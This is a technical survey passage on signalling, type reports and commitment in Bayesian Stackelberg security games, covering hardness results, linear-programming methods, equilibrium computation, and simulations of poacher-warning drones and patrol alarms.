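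An honest product-2 start-up enters on three days, when the team is never on product 2, and earns 3. If it claims to work on product 1, entering on the two days when it hears "enter" earns nothing on average, because the team is on vacation on one and on product 2 on the other. Its best choice is to enter when it hears "stay out", which earns 6 − 3 = 3, so it gains nothing by lying. A product-1 start-up earns 4 whether it lies or tells the truth. The vacation is useful because it rewards honesty. An honest start-up can profit from the vacation day, but for a liar the firm mixes that day with enough bad days to cancel the profit.

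Product-1 start-ups stay out on 9 of every 11 days and product-2 start-ups on 8. If the two types are equally common, the firm gets 17/22, or about 0.773, which is the published figure. With the stated probabilities, it gets 171/220, or about 0.777, and this policy is still the best truthful one.

| | Stated probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45 | Equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No signals | 0.55 | 0.5 |
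| Signals, start-up must be induced to tell the truth | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Signals, firm sees the type | 0.8625 | 0.875 |

The payoffs rank in the same order in every game, although they may be equal, as they are in zero-sum games. Asking for a report is never worse than sending no information, because nobody has a reason to lie to a defender who sends none.

Type reports have a similar effect when the signals concern a state of nature. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) considers an informed sender who does not know the receiver's type. No efficient algorithm can approximate the sender's best scheme within any constant factor, even with a single receiver. The problem becomes tractable if the sender offers a menu with one scheme per type and the receiver picks from it. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm for a broader model that also covers contracts,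 again by letting the recommendations depend on the agent's type.

### Why security games are harder

The linear program lists every defender action, but in a security game these actions are deployments, and there are far too many to list. Without signals, coverage probabilities can often replace the list of deployments, but they are not enough when the defender sends different signals to several attacker types.

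Xu, Freeman and colleagues measure the difficulty by the number of targets that interest each type. An attacker is not interested in a target if he would rather strike some other fully guarded target than this one unguarded. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if no type is interested in more than four targets, any guard can stand anywhere, and the defender's payoffs do not depend on the attacker's type.

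Xu gives the proof, which starts from 3-SAT. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the defender has $n$ guards. Each variable has one target and its negation has another, and there are two further targets, a reward target and a punishment target. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes the reward target, −1 if he strikes the punishment target, and 0 otherwise. An unguarded target counts as a true literal. (Xu describes guarded targets as the true ones, but the listed payoffs need the reverse.) The attacker is equally likely to be any of $m+3n$ types:

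- There are $2n$ counting types, one for each literal. Such an attacker strikes the reward target only if he is certain that his literal's target has a guard. With $n$ guards, at most $n$ of these types can do so.
- There are $n$ pair types, one for each variable. Such an attacker strikes the punishment target unless he is certain that one particular target of his variable's two is unguarded. This discourages the defender from guarding both.
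- There are $m$ clause types, one for each clause. Such an attacker strikes the punishment target unless he is certain that a particular literal in his clause is unguarded, and therefore true.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the defender guards all the false literals, tells everyone exactly where the guards are, and gets $n/(m+3n)$. If no assignment satisfies it, then in every deployment she either places fewer than $n$ guards on literals or sends some attacker to the punishment target, so she gets at most $(n-1)/(m+3n)$. Vaguer signals cannot help her, because each type does what she wants only when he is certain. The truth-telling constraints make no difference, because under full disclosure every type receives the same information.

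The two payoffs differ by $1/(m+3n)$, so an additive FPTAS could distinguish them, and therefore none exists unless P = NP. The difference shrinks as the formula grows, so this proof does not rule out a PTAS.

### One target or none

The problem becomes easy again if each attacker type is interested in only one target and both sides get a payoff of 0 when he stays away. Xu, Freeman and colleagues were thinking of fare evasion, where a passenger can either ride without paying from the nearest station or buy a ticket.

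An attacker who stays away gets the same payoff wherever the guards are, so the defender's signal to each type only has to depend on whether his own target is guarded. Four probabilities describe a type's signals, one for each combination of a guarded or unguarded target and a recommendation to attack or stay away. The two for a guarded target must add up to the target's coverage, and the two for an unguarded target must add up to one minus the coverage. With 10 inspectors and 50 metro stations, each the target of one type, the linear program has 250 unknowns (four signal probabilities and one coverage probability per station), although there are about 10 billion ways to place the inspectors. Solving it gives both the signals for each station and the division of inspectors among stations.

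This result assumes that each passenger sees only the sign meant for him. If passengers choose which sign to consult, one who has no interest in riding from station B may still want to know whether an inspector is there, because that inspector cannot also be at the passenger's own station. The product-2 start-up exploited this kind of information. Xu, Freeman and colleagues note that their proof does not extend to passengers who choose which sign to consult, and they leave open what happens when different types share the signals they receive.

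### Two arbitrary targets

When each type is interested in two targets and the guards matter at both, Xu, Freeman and colleagues have evidence but no proof that the game itself is hard. The usual way to solve a linear program with too many deployments to list is through its dual, which requires a defender oracle, a procedure that finds the best deployment for given weights. In ordinary security games with interchangeable guards, the oracle picks the targets with the largest weights. Here each attacker type adds a more complicated term, the largest of several weighted sums over the guarded targets.

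Xu shows that this oracle problem is NP-hard. In the reduction, the nodes of any given graph are the targets, and each link has an attacker type interested in the two targets it joins. With suitable weights, each type adds 1 to the score if exactly one of its two targets has a guard, and 0 otherwise. The oracle must then choose $k$ nodes to guard so that as many links as possible join a chosen node to an unchosen one, which is a version of the NP-hard maximum cut problem. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three links can do so.

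The construction shows that coverage probabilities are no longer enough, because a type's signals can depend on whether the guards are at the first target, the second, both or neither. The probabilities for different pairs of targets must be consistent with a single distribution over deployments, and checking this is difficult. Still, an actual game might never produce the weights used in the proof, so a method that avoids the general oracle could exist.

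### Several defender types

The defender often knows more than the attacker about which targets are valuable or vulnerable. Xu, Freeman and colleagues represent this knowledge as her type. The attacker now has a single type and knows only how likely each defender type is. The defender commits to a mixed strategy for each of her types and to a scheme whose signals can reveal something about both her type and her action.

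When the defender has several types, the game without signals can be solved efficiently with one linear program for each attacker action. With signals, a single program is enough if the actions can be listed. Its obedience constraints average over the defender's types because the attacker doesn't know which type he faces.

In a security game, let $p_{\theta j}$ be the probability that a type-$\theta$ defender sends the signal that recommends attacking target $j$, and let $x_{\theta j}(t)$ be the coverage of target $t$ given that type and signal. If the attacker strikes $t$ after this signal, his expected payoff, multiplied by the probability of the signal, is

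$$\sum_\theta\lambda_\theta\,p_{\theta j}\Bigl[x_{\theta j}(t)\,U_c(t,\theta)+\bigl(1-x_{\theta j}(t)\bigr)U_u(t,\theta)\Bigr],$$

where $\lambda_\theta$ is now the probability of defender type $\theta$, and $U_c$ and $U_u$ are the attacker's payoffs at a covered and an uncovered target. The products of $p$ and $x$ make the program quadratic, and quadratic programs can be hard to solve. The remedy is to replace each product with a new unknown, $y_{\theta j}(t)=p_{\theta j}\,x_{\theta j}(t)$. The payoff becomes

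$$\sum_\theta\lambda_\theta\Bigl[y_{\theta j}(t)\,U_c(t,\theta)+\bigl(p_{\theta j}-y_{\theta j}(t)\bigr)U_u(t,\theta)\Bigr],$$

which is linear in $y$ and $p$. The defender's own payoff changes in the same way.

The limits on coverage also change. With $k$ interchangeable guards, the coverage numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $k$. Multiplying by $p$ gives new unknowns that lie between 0 and $p$ and add up to at most $kp$. In general, any linear limits $Ax\le b$ become $Ay\le pb$, which is linear in the new unknowns. The defender recovers the coverage by dividing $y$ by $p$. A signal with $p=0$ needs no special treatment, because coverage is bounded and so every $y$ for that signal must be 0.

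The method also works with complicated schedules, such as those of air marshals. It needs only a polynomial-time procedure that finds the best deployment for given weights on the targets, which the ellipsoid method then uses to compute the solution. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues had already solved a similar model for identical guards without scheduling constraints.

The two models differ in when the defender draws her deployment. With several defender types, she knows her type and can choose the signal first, then draw a matching deployment. Only the coverage that follows each signal matters. With several attacker types, she draws the deployment before she knows the attacker's type, so the same distribution over deployments has to support a different set of signals for each type.

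### When attackers are free to lie

Li and Zhu drop the truth-telling constraints and let each attacker report whatever type suits him, while the defender anticipates the lies. Her payoff can jump when a small change in the policy leads some type of attacker to switch his report. They assume that an attacker who is indifferent between two reports follows a fixed rule, such as choosing the type listed first, and under this assumption an exact equilibrium may not exist.

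In the market example, the best truthful policy leaves both kinds of start-up indifferent between honesty and lying. If indifferent start-ups always claim to work on product 1, the firm gets only about 0.53. The firm can make honesty strictly better for product-2 start-ups by recommending "stay out" slightly less often, which lets it get as close to 0.777 as it likes without reaching it.

Li and Zhu prove that a defender can get within any $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff by checking a finite list of policies. The bound on the running time grows faster than exponentially with the number of types, so the method suits only small games. The defender cannot do better by tolerating lies than she does with the best truthful policy. If some types lie under a policy, she could instead offer each type the signals he would have obtained by lying, and he would then have no reason to lie. The polynomial-time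 program with truth-telling constraints therefore gives an upper bound on her payoff.

They also consider a defender who does not know how common each type is. She meets a new attacker in every round and re-solves the truth-telling program using the type frequencies seen so far. If she has $M$ actions, her total shortfall after $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most of the order of $\sqrt{MT\log T}$, so her average shortfall per round tends to zero. This result requires attackers who care only about the current round. Li and Zhu cite earlier work on attackers who imitate another type to mislead a defender who is learning. Such an attacker can convince her that the game is zero-sum, and she then gets no more than she could have secured without learning anything about his payoffs.

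Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also study defenders who learn about attacker types, but in these models the defender commits to a mixed strategy and sends no signals. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, the defender predicts the type from other information and then plays the best strategy against that one type, which avoids the NP-hard problem if the prediction is easy to learn. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) allows several attackers at once. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the defender does not know the types. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) lets the strength of an attack vary along with the attacker's type.

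### Private signals to several defenders

Some conservation areas have several patrol organizations, each concerned with its own species. Zhou, Spivey and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design for Multiple Interdependent Defenders*, add a principal, such as the national park office, who learns the poacher's type from local informants. The principal sends a private recommendation to each defender and to the attacker. Each defender can fully protect one target at some cost.

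In one example, one agency protects a species found in regions A and B, and another protects a species found in B and C. A poacher wants only the first species with probability 3/7, only the second with probability 3/7, and both with probability 1/7. If the park office tells both agencies which species the poacher wants, an agency whose species is safe has no reason to help the other. The office does better to tell each agency only whether the poacher wants the other agency's species. If he does, there is a one-in-four chance that he wants both, so the agency keeps patrolling the shared region B. The other agency can then concentrate on the region where its species is most valuable.

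Zhou and colleagues report that private signals cut the average loss almost by half, from 4.25 to 2.21, but their calculation of the first figure swaps the probabilities of the two poacher types. With the stated probabilities, the losses of 36/13 from a poacher who wants one species and 4.5 from one who wants both average to 3.02. That is still too high, because at the patrol frequencies that give the 4.5, the poacher who wants both always strikes region B, and either agency would do better to patrol it more. If the agencies instead left him indifferent among the three regions, the average would be about 2.84, and private signals would reduce it by a little over a fifth.

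Zhou and colleagues prove that the principal can find the best scheme in polynomial time, even though there are exponentially many combinations of recommendations. They first show that she never needs to send two defenders to the same target, since the one with the lower cost can go alone. They then apply the ellipsoid method to the dual program. For a given attacker type and recommended target, the search for a violated constraint reduces to finding a minimum-cost assignment of defenders to targets, with a separate cost for each pair. This is a matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Without a principal, finding an equilibrium among several defenders is NP-hard.

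The principal here knows the attacker's type before deploying the defenders, so she can place them differently for different types. A single defender who learns the type only after deploying cannot do this, which is why her problem is harder even though she has nobody to coordinate.

Zhou and colleagues also solve a version in which the players decide whether to follow the recommendations before hearing them. This version can be solved with a linear program of polynomial size, because it needs only the probability, for each attacker type, that the principal sends the attacker to one target and a given defender to another, instead of the probability of every full set of recommendations. It assumes that players will follow even a recommendation that turns out to be bad for them, which agencies bound by an agreement might do but a poacher has little reason to do.

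### Tractable and intractable cases

The table covers defenders who commit in advance. "Listed" means the input includes payoffs for every action, and "security" means the defender chooses among exponentially many deployments.

| Private information | Game | Signals | Computing the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Listed | None | Polynomial |
| Attacker's type | Listed | None, or the same for all types | NP-hard, even to approximate within a non-trivial ratio |
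| Attacker's type | Listed | One scheme per type, defender sees the type | Polynomial |
| Attacker's type | Listed | One scheme per type, truthful reports required | Polynomial |
| Attacker's type | Listed | One scheme per type, lies allowed and ties broken by a fixed rule | Exact optimum may not exist; Li and Zhu's approximation takes more than exponential time in the number of types |
| Attacker's type, up to four targets of interest | Security | One scheme per type, with or without truthful reports | NP-hard |
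| Attacker's type, two arbitrary targets of interest | Security | One scheme per type, with or without truthful reports | Defender oracle NP-hard; the game itself is unsettled |
| Attacker's type, one target or staying away | Security | One scheme per type | Polynomial if each type sees only his own signal; unsettled if he must report truthfully |
| Defender's type | Listed | One scheme | Polynomial |
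| Defender's type | Security | One scheme | Polynomial whenever the best deployment for given target weights is |
| Attacker's type, known to a principal | Security, several defenders | Private recommendations | Polynomial |

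## Equilibria when the defender cannot commit

Commitment helps the defender only if the attacker learns her plan before he acts. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out that she may not know whether he can learn it. If he can't, the players in effect move simultaneously, and the usual prediction is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which no type of either player gains by changing only its own strategy.

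### A thief and a vandal

In the Bayesian simple security game in Conitzer's October 2026 note, the defender covers any $r$ targets and the attacker, who knows his type, strikes one. The defender's payoff from a strike on target $t$ is $D_u(t)$ if the target is uncovered and $D_c(t)\ge D_u(t)$ if it is covered. An attacker of type $\theta$ gets $A^\theta_u(t)$ if the target is uncovered and $A^\theta_c(t)\le A^\theta_u(t)$ if it is covered. The input lists every target, type and payoff.

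Let $x_t$ be the coverage of target $t$ and $y_t$ the probability that some attacker strikes it, averaged over the types. Two conditions define an equilibrium:

- Each type strikes only targets where $(1-x_t)A^\theta_u(t)+x_tA^\theta_c(t)$ is as large as possible.
- The defender puts her resources where they save her the most, which means where $y_t\,[D_c(t)-D_u(t)]$ is largest.

In the following example, the defender has one guard for two targets. Every player gets 0 from an attack on a guarded target, and the table gives the payoffs from an attack on an unguarded one.

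| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's gain (probability 0.7) | 2 | 1 |
| Vandal's gain (probability 0.3) | 1 | 1 |
| Defender's loss | 2 | 3 |

In equilibrium, the guard stands at the first target with probability 2/3. The thief's expected payoff is then 2/3 at either target, while the vandal's is 1/3 at the first and 2/3 at the second, so the vandal strikes the second. The defender is willing to randomize only if the guard prevents the same expected loss at either target, so $2y_1=3y_2$ and $y_1=0.6$. The thief must therefore strike the first target with probability 6/7. The defender's expected loss is 1.2, and the equilibrium is unique.

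If attackers could observe her plan, the defender would do better to cover each target with probability 1/2. The thief would strike the first target. The vandal would be indifferent and, by the usual tie-breaking convention, would do the same, so she would lose only 1. She cannot get this result when both sides move at once, because if every attacker went to the first target, she would want to always guard it, and the attackers would expect that.

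The difference arises because the attacker has two possible types. Against the thief alone, the defender's best coverage of the first target is 2/3 with or without commitment, and against the vandal alone it is 1/2 either way. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in security games without types, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy under certain conditions. Under those conditions, she can play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

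### Why equilibrium may be the easier problem

Linear programming quickly finds the defender's best commitment in an ordinary two-player game whose moves are all listed. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder. It is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Conitzer observes that in Bayesian simple security games, commitment seems to be the harder problem. In *Catcher-Evader Games*, Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) prove that finding the best commitment in these games is NP-hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. Their proof uses the same kinds of attacker type as Xu's proof for signals. They also give an algorithm for finding an equilibrium that is fast in experiments.

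The best commitment is hard to compute because the defender has to plan for the replies of all the types. In equilibrium she takes the attacks as given and considers only how much a guard would reduce her losses. In the example, suppose that every strike on the first target, guarded or not, added 10 to her loss. The equilibrium strategies would stay the same, because no placement of the guard avoids the extra loss. If she could commit, however, she would raise the coverage of the first target from 1/2 to 2/3 to lure attackers elsewhere. At 2/3 the thief is indifferent between the targets and, by the usual convention, attacks the second, as the vandal does.

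Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr had solved a closely related problem in 2011. Their attacker has a single known type but can strike several targets at once, and payoffs add up over the targets. *Where to Hide the Traps* notes that computing an equilibrium of this game takes polynomial time, while computing the best commitment is NP-hard. The two problems are similar because a type with probability 0.3 contributes strikes much as three tenths of an attacking resource would. They differ because a single attacker's resources all share the same preferences, while different types have different preferences.

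Both algorithms begin with a defender who has no guards, so that every attacker strikes his favourite target. They then add guarding little by little and keep the players in equilibrium throughout. (Half a guard means a guard who is present half the time.) With the thief and the vandal, this works as follows:

1. Up to half a guard, all the coverage goes to the first target. The thief strikes there and the vandal strikes the second, so a full guard would save 1.4 at the first target and 0.9 at the second.
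2. At half a guard, the thief becomes indifferent, and any more coverage of the first target alone would drive him away. The algorithm moves some of his strikes to the second target until a guard would save 1.2 at either.
3. From then on, coverage rises at both targets, twice as fast at the second, which keeps the thief indifferent. With one full guard it reaches 2/3 and 1/3.

An attacker type that is indifferent between two targets fixes the ratio in which their coverage may grow, and another type may require a different ratio. Li and colleagues resolve this conflict with a step that the 2011 algorithm did not need. They exchange strikes between types while keeping the total at each target the same. The ratios multiply along chains of types and targets, so taking logarithms turns the exchange into a minimum-cost flow problem, the standard problem of sending goods through a network at the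 lowest total cost.

Each step takes polynomial time, but the only proven limit on the number of steps is exponential. For $K$ types and $m$ targets, the limit is $2m+4m\cdot3^{Km}$, which is about $2\times10^{49}$ for ten of each. The algorithm was far quicker when Li and colleagues ran it on 20 random games of each size, with equal numbers of types and targets. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the size, and the time per step grew roughly as its cube. Tests on random games could easily miss a rare family of bad cases, although they looked for one and did not find it. They also proved that computing an equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a minimum-cost matching, so a linear-time algorithm is unlikely.

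The open problem in Conitzer's note, which dates back to a 2015 research programme, is whether any algorithm always finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. In the blog post *More on AI and math*, Conitzer reports giving it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in 2026. The model did not solve it but identified some approaches and some solvable special cases. The main variant of a second open problem from the same post has since been solved, but nobody appears to have published a solution to the equilibrium problem by early December 2026.

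Guarantees for Bayesian games in general are much weaker. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games in which every type has two actions. The algorithm finds strategies where no type can gain more than 0.191 by deviating, on a normalized payoff scale.

### Choosing among equilibria

A game can have several equilibria, and if the players aim for different ones, their strategies may not form an equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A game is interchangeable if any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. In such a game, the defender can compute any equilibrium and play her strategy from it. All zero-sum games are interchangeable.

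Li and colleagues state that all the games in their framework are interchangeable, but a coincidence in the numbers can make this false. Suppose the defender has one guard for three targets, and loses 1 if an attacker strikes an unguarded target and nothing if the target is guarded. Three types of attacker are equally common, and the table lists their payoffs for an unguarded and then a guarded strike.

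| Type | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| B | 2, 0 | 3, −3 | 0, −1 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

In one equilibrium, the guard always stands at target 3, and A, B and C strike targets 1, 2 and 3 respectively. In another, the guard divides his time equally between targets 1 and 2, A strikes target 2, B strikes target 1, and C still strikes target 3. Each target receives a third of the strikes in both equilibria, so the guard is equally useful at every target. But the guard's strategy from the first equilibrium cannot be combined with the strikes from the second. If the guard stays at target 3 while A strikes target 2, A receives a payoff of 2 but could get 3 by striking target 1, so this combination is not an equilibrium.

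The mismatch hurts only the attackers, because the defender's coverage is still a best reply to what they do. The lemma behind Li and colleagues' theorem implies that this holds whenever covering an attacked target always helps the defender. She therefore has no difficult choice to make, even where full interchangeability fails.

Conitzer's 2026 note makes a narrower claim than the 2016 theorem. It cites a result by OpenAI's model ChatGPT-6 Astra that generic games of this type are interchangeable. "Generic" means exceptions require a coincidence in the payoffs or probabilities, such as the exactly equal savings in this example.

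### When attackers see part of the plan

Attackers often see some security measures and miss others. For example, a guard may stand at a visible gate or at one of two hidden posts. An attacker who watches for long enough learns how often the guard is at the gate, but not how he divides the rest of his time. Conitzer's 2016 model of partial commitment groups together the defender's moves that look the same from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often she uses each group, but within a group she will always choose the move that suits her best, because nobody could detect the difference.

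The following game extends the two-row example from the introduction to commitment. Attackers cannot tell a from b, or c from d.

| | Attacker plays A | Attacker plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

With full commitment, the defender mixes a and b and gets 6.5. That plan now fails because a is always better for her than b, so the attacker would assume that she never plays b. Her best remaining plan is to play a and d half the time each, while the attacker plays A and B half the time each. She is then indifferent between c and d, so her promise to play d is credible. She gets 3.5, compared with 2 if the attacker could observe nothing.

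Finding the best plan of this kind is NP-hard even when every group contains only two moves. The difficulty disappears if the defender can set up an independent mediator, who draws a pair of moves from an announced distribution and privately recommends one to each player. Let $p(r,c)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends $r$ to her and $c$ to him. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are her payoff and his, the optimum solves

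$$\max_p \sum_{r,c}p(r,c)\,u_1(r,c)$$

subject to

$$\sum_r p(r,c)\,[u_2(r,c')-u_2(r,c)]\le 0\ \text{ for all } c,c',$$

$$\sum_c p(r,c)\,[u_1(r',c)-u_1(r,c)]\le 0\ \text{ for all } r,r' \text{ in the same group},$$

where the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a linear program, so it takes only polynomial time. Without a mediator the players randomize independently, and $p(r,c)$ has to be a product of two unknown probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

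The mediator can also greatly increase the defender's payoff, which in one of Conitzer's games rises from 1 without recommendations to 19/3 with them. But the scheme works only if the defender does not know what the mediator told the attacker. If she did, she could switch between moves that look alike and raise her payoff to 31/3 for as long as he kept obeying. He would anticipate this and ignore the advice. She cannot send the signals herself either, because a signal that both players see does not help her in a one-stage game. The mediator must also publish the defender's recommendation after each round, or she could switch undetected between groups of look-alike moves.

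These requirements are hard to meet in security, where few attackers would take private advice from a mediator the defender appointed. The linear program is still useful because its optimum is never below what the defender can get without signals, so it gives an upper bound on what a partly observed defender can get.

### How fragile the best commitment is

When attackers do observe the defender, her best commitment often leaves some attacker indifferent and relies on him to choose the reply she prefers. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment unstable if the attacker has another equally good reply that would leave the defender worse off. They show that if the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 her best commitment is unique and is either a pure strategy or unstable.

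The reason is that her payoff is linear in her mixed strategy as long as the attacker's reply stays the same, so an optimal mixture lies at a point where his reply is about to change. He is indifferent there between at least two moves, which would be equally good for her only by coincidence. The difference is usually not negligible. If her payoffs are drawn uniformly from $[-W, W]$, the probability that her best commitment is mixed and the difference is at most $\Delta$ is no more than a constant times $\Delta/W$. Zero-sum games are an exception because all his best replies give her the same payoff.

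In a security game, the defender's payoff depends only on which target is attacked and whether she covered it. Security games are therefore a small subset of all games, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. The same fragility still appears in the game with the thief and the vandal. If the defender covers each target with probability 1/2 and the vandal breaks his tie the other way, her loss rises from 1 to 1.15.

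The defender can avoid relying on ties by covering the first target slightly less. At a coverage of 0.49, the vandal strictly prefers the first target and she loses 1.02. But he gains only 0.02 by choosing it over the second, so a small error of judgement could still lead him to choose the second. At 0.45, his gain is 0.10 and her loss is 1.10. Below 0.425, her loss exceeds the 1.15 she was trying to avoid.

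Bulinski and colleagues warn that a defender with scheduling constraints may be unable to make even a small adjustment of this kind, so predictions that assume the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour can be too optimistic. They recommend choosing the commitment by how well it performs when the attacker's reply is unfavourable to the defender, including replies that are slightly worse for the attacker than his best one.

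## Simulations of signalling in security games

Researchers generate and solve many games to study how long a program takes on an ordinary game and how much signals usually help. Hardness theorems and proofs that signals can help do not establish either. Most of these experiments draw payoffs at random, and all of them assume that the attacker chooses the best reply given his beliefs.

### Random games with several attacker types

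Xu, Freeman and colleagues compared three policies for a defender who faces several types of attacker: no signals, a separate signal for each type, and separate signals with truth-telling constraints. The defender's payoffs were random whole numbers from −5 to 5. Each attacker payoff combined the negative of the defender's payoff with an independent random number, which had weight α. The game was zero-sum at α = 0, and the players' payoffs were unrelated at α = 1. Every reported figure is an average over 50 games.

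The running-time experiments set α to 0.5 and varied the number of actions up to 15 with five types, then the number of types up to 15 with five actions. The linear programs with signals were much faster than DOBBS, a leading mixed-integer program for the game without signals. Truth-telling constraints slowed the linear programs down. Without them, running time hardly rose with the number of actions or types.

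The problem without signals is NP-hard, but Xu, Freeman and colleagues plot average solution times below 10 seconds for it. With 15 types and five actions, trying every combination of replies would mean solving about 30 billion linear programs, so DOBBS must skip nearly all of them. At these sizes, the polynomial-time method was a few seconds faster. The games were ordinary matrix games with every action listed, so the experiment did not test the NP-hard case in which a defender with many possible deployments sends a separate signal to each type.

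Signalling brought no gain at α = 0, as the theory requires. With ten actions and five types, the gain was largest at about α = 0.7 and then declined. Xu, Freeman and colleagues attribute the decline to outcomes that both players like. Such outcomes are common in random games when the payoffs are unrelated, and the players can then reach them through commitment alone.

### Drones that warn poachers

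Conservation drones with thermal cameras can spot poachers at night but cannot stop them. A drone can turn on its lights to suggest that rangers are coming, even when no ranger is close enough to respond. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a model in which the best signalling scheme the defender can commit to always flashes the lights when a ranger is nearby and sometimes flashes them when none is. It reports that coordinating deployment and signals this way significantly benefited the rangers in simulations.

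*Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues, 2022) tests algorithms for a harder version of the game, in which drones can miss poachers and poachers can misread the drones' lights. The defender commits to a probability distribution over deployments and to a signalling scheme. The attacker knows both, picks a node of a graph, and attacks or flees after seeing the signal there. Rangers can respond to a drone's report from a neighbouring node, or move one step if nobody reports anything.

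Real data on the positions of animals and rangers are secret, so Żychowski and colleagues generated 342 games with up to 100 nodes. They drew the rate at which drones miss poachers and the rate at which poachers misread warnings uniformly between 0 and 1, so each rate averaged one half.

The exact method solves one linear program for each node, with a variable for every deployment. A 20-node game has roughly three rangers and ten drones, which the defender can place in about 22 million ways before any ranger moves. The exact method ran out of its 128 gigabytes of memory on larger games, and the comparison with exact optima covers only 30 small games.

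The evolutionary algorithm keeps 200 candidate plans. In each generation it combines some plans, changes others at random and tends to keep the ones that do best against the attacker's best reply. The table compares the algorithm with the strongest earlier heuristic, a branch-and-price method that adds deployments gradually. Sparse graphs have about two links per node, moderate graphs link each node to about half the others, and dense graphs link almost every pair. Locally dense graphs consist of cliques with a few links between them, like patrol areas joined by roads.

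| Graphs | Shortfall from optimum, evolutionary | Shortfall, branch-and-price | Average payoff in all games, evolutionary | Average payoff, branch-and-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.90 | 0.00 | −91.32 | −86.01 |
| Moderate | 1.51 | 7.92 | −69.92 | −72.75 |
| Dense | 1.98 | 9.25 | −51.47 | −57.98 |
| Locally dense | 1.42 | 3.16 | −54.36 | −57.80 |

The evolutionary algorithm usually came within 1–3% of the optimum but reached it in only 5 of the 30 small games, compared with 12 for branch-and-price. These shortfalls are for the best of 30 runs, so a single run would typically do a little worse. The algorithm gave the best result in 200 of the 342 games overall, but its average advantage was not statistically significant at the 5% level because it did worse on sparse graphs. It needed less than 150 megabytes of memory even with 100 nodes. The optimal payoffs in the larger games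 are unknown, so the table shows only which heuristic did better in those games.

Żychowski and colleagues also adapted the method of *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (2020) to their games. The adapted version did far worse than the other methods, with an average payoff of about −420 on sparse graphs. The original was designed for zero-sum games on grids, so the poor result may be due as much to the adaptation as to the method.

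The study compares algorithms but does not include a defender who sends no signals, so it does not estimate how much the warnings help. According to Żychowski and colleagues, under the computed plans the lights rarely come on when a ranger is about to arrive and often come on when no ranger is near. This is puzzling, because an attacker who knew it would treat the lights as a sign of safety. The likely cause is inconsistent notation. The paper defines one set of probabilities as the chance of leaving the lights off, but its payoff formula uses them as the chance of turning the lights on. If the formula is right, the plans agree with the scheme in *AI for Social Impact*.

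### Alarms that the defender receives

*Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015) models a patrolling game in which the defender receives the signals. An alarm indicates that an attack has begun but only narrows down its location. The defender commits to a patrolling plan, but neither player chooses the probability of each alarm, which is a fixed property of the sensors. The game is zero-sum up to a constant. The attacker can see where the defender's single patroller is, and each target has a deadline by which the patroller must arrive.

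If the alarms never miss an attack, the defender should keep the patroller at one well-chosen node and respond from there. Moving around cannot help, because the attacker would wait until the patroller reached the worst position on the route. Choosing the routes to take after an alarm is the difficult part. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every node exactly once, is NP-hard.

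Basilico and colleagues tested games modelled on their hardness proof. Every node was a target, one alarm covered them all, and a patroller could reach all *n* targets in time only by visiting a new one on each of the *n* − 1 turns. They generated 100 random graphs for each combination of size and link density. Their best exact algorithm handled up to about 16 targets, and larger games usually took more than 10,000 seconds. A faster heuristic based on the same algorithm averaged more than 80% of the optimal value wherever they could check it. A second heuristic sometimes averaged below 40%.

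Basilico and colleagues also modelled the site of Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, with about 170 targets, and solved the model exactly. Each camera's alarm narrowed an attack to a small group of neighbouring targets, and only about 2% of all pairs of locations had a direct link, so few routes were possible. The best plan was to wait near the centre of the site, even if the alarms missed about 30% of attacks. The researchers estimated the targets' values and deadlines themselves, from expected crowds and escape times.

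The contrast between 16 and 170 targets shows how much structure can matter, but the smaller games were not necessarily the hardest of their size. If the share of linked pairs stays fixed as a random graph grows, each node gets more links and a path through all the nodes becomes easier to find. The heuristic that sometimes averaged below 40% improved once these graphs were large enough and eventually overtook the other, whose results stayed roughly constant. Both heuristics had the most trouble when the number of links per node stayed constant as the graph grew.

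### Signals about a moving resource

A moving target defence keeps changing a computer system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, models a defender who can move a resource from its current node to any other. Moving it with probability $q$ lowers her payoff by $c_dq^2$. The attacker can strike one node, which lowers his payoff by $c_a$, and if the resource is there, he gains 1 and she loses 1. The defender commits to a signalling scheme in advance, so despite the paper's title, the model is not a classical signalling game.

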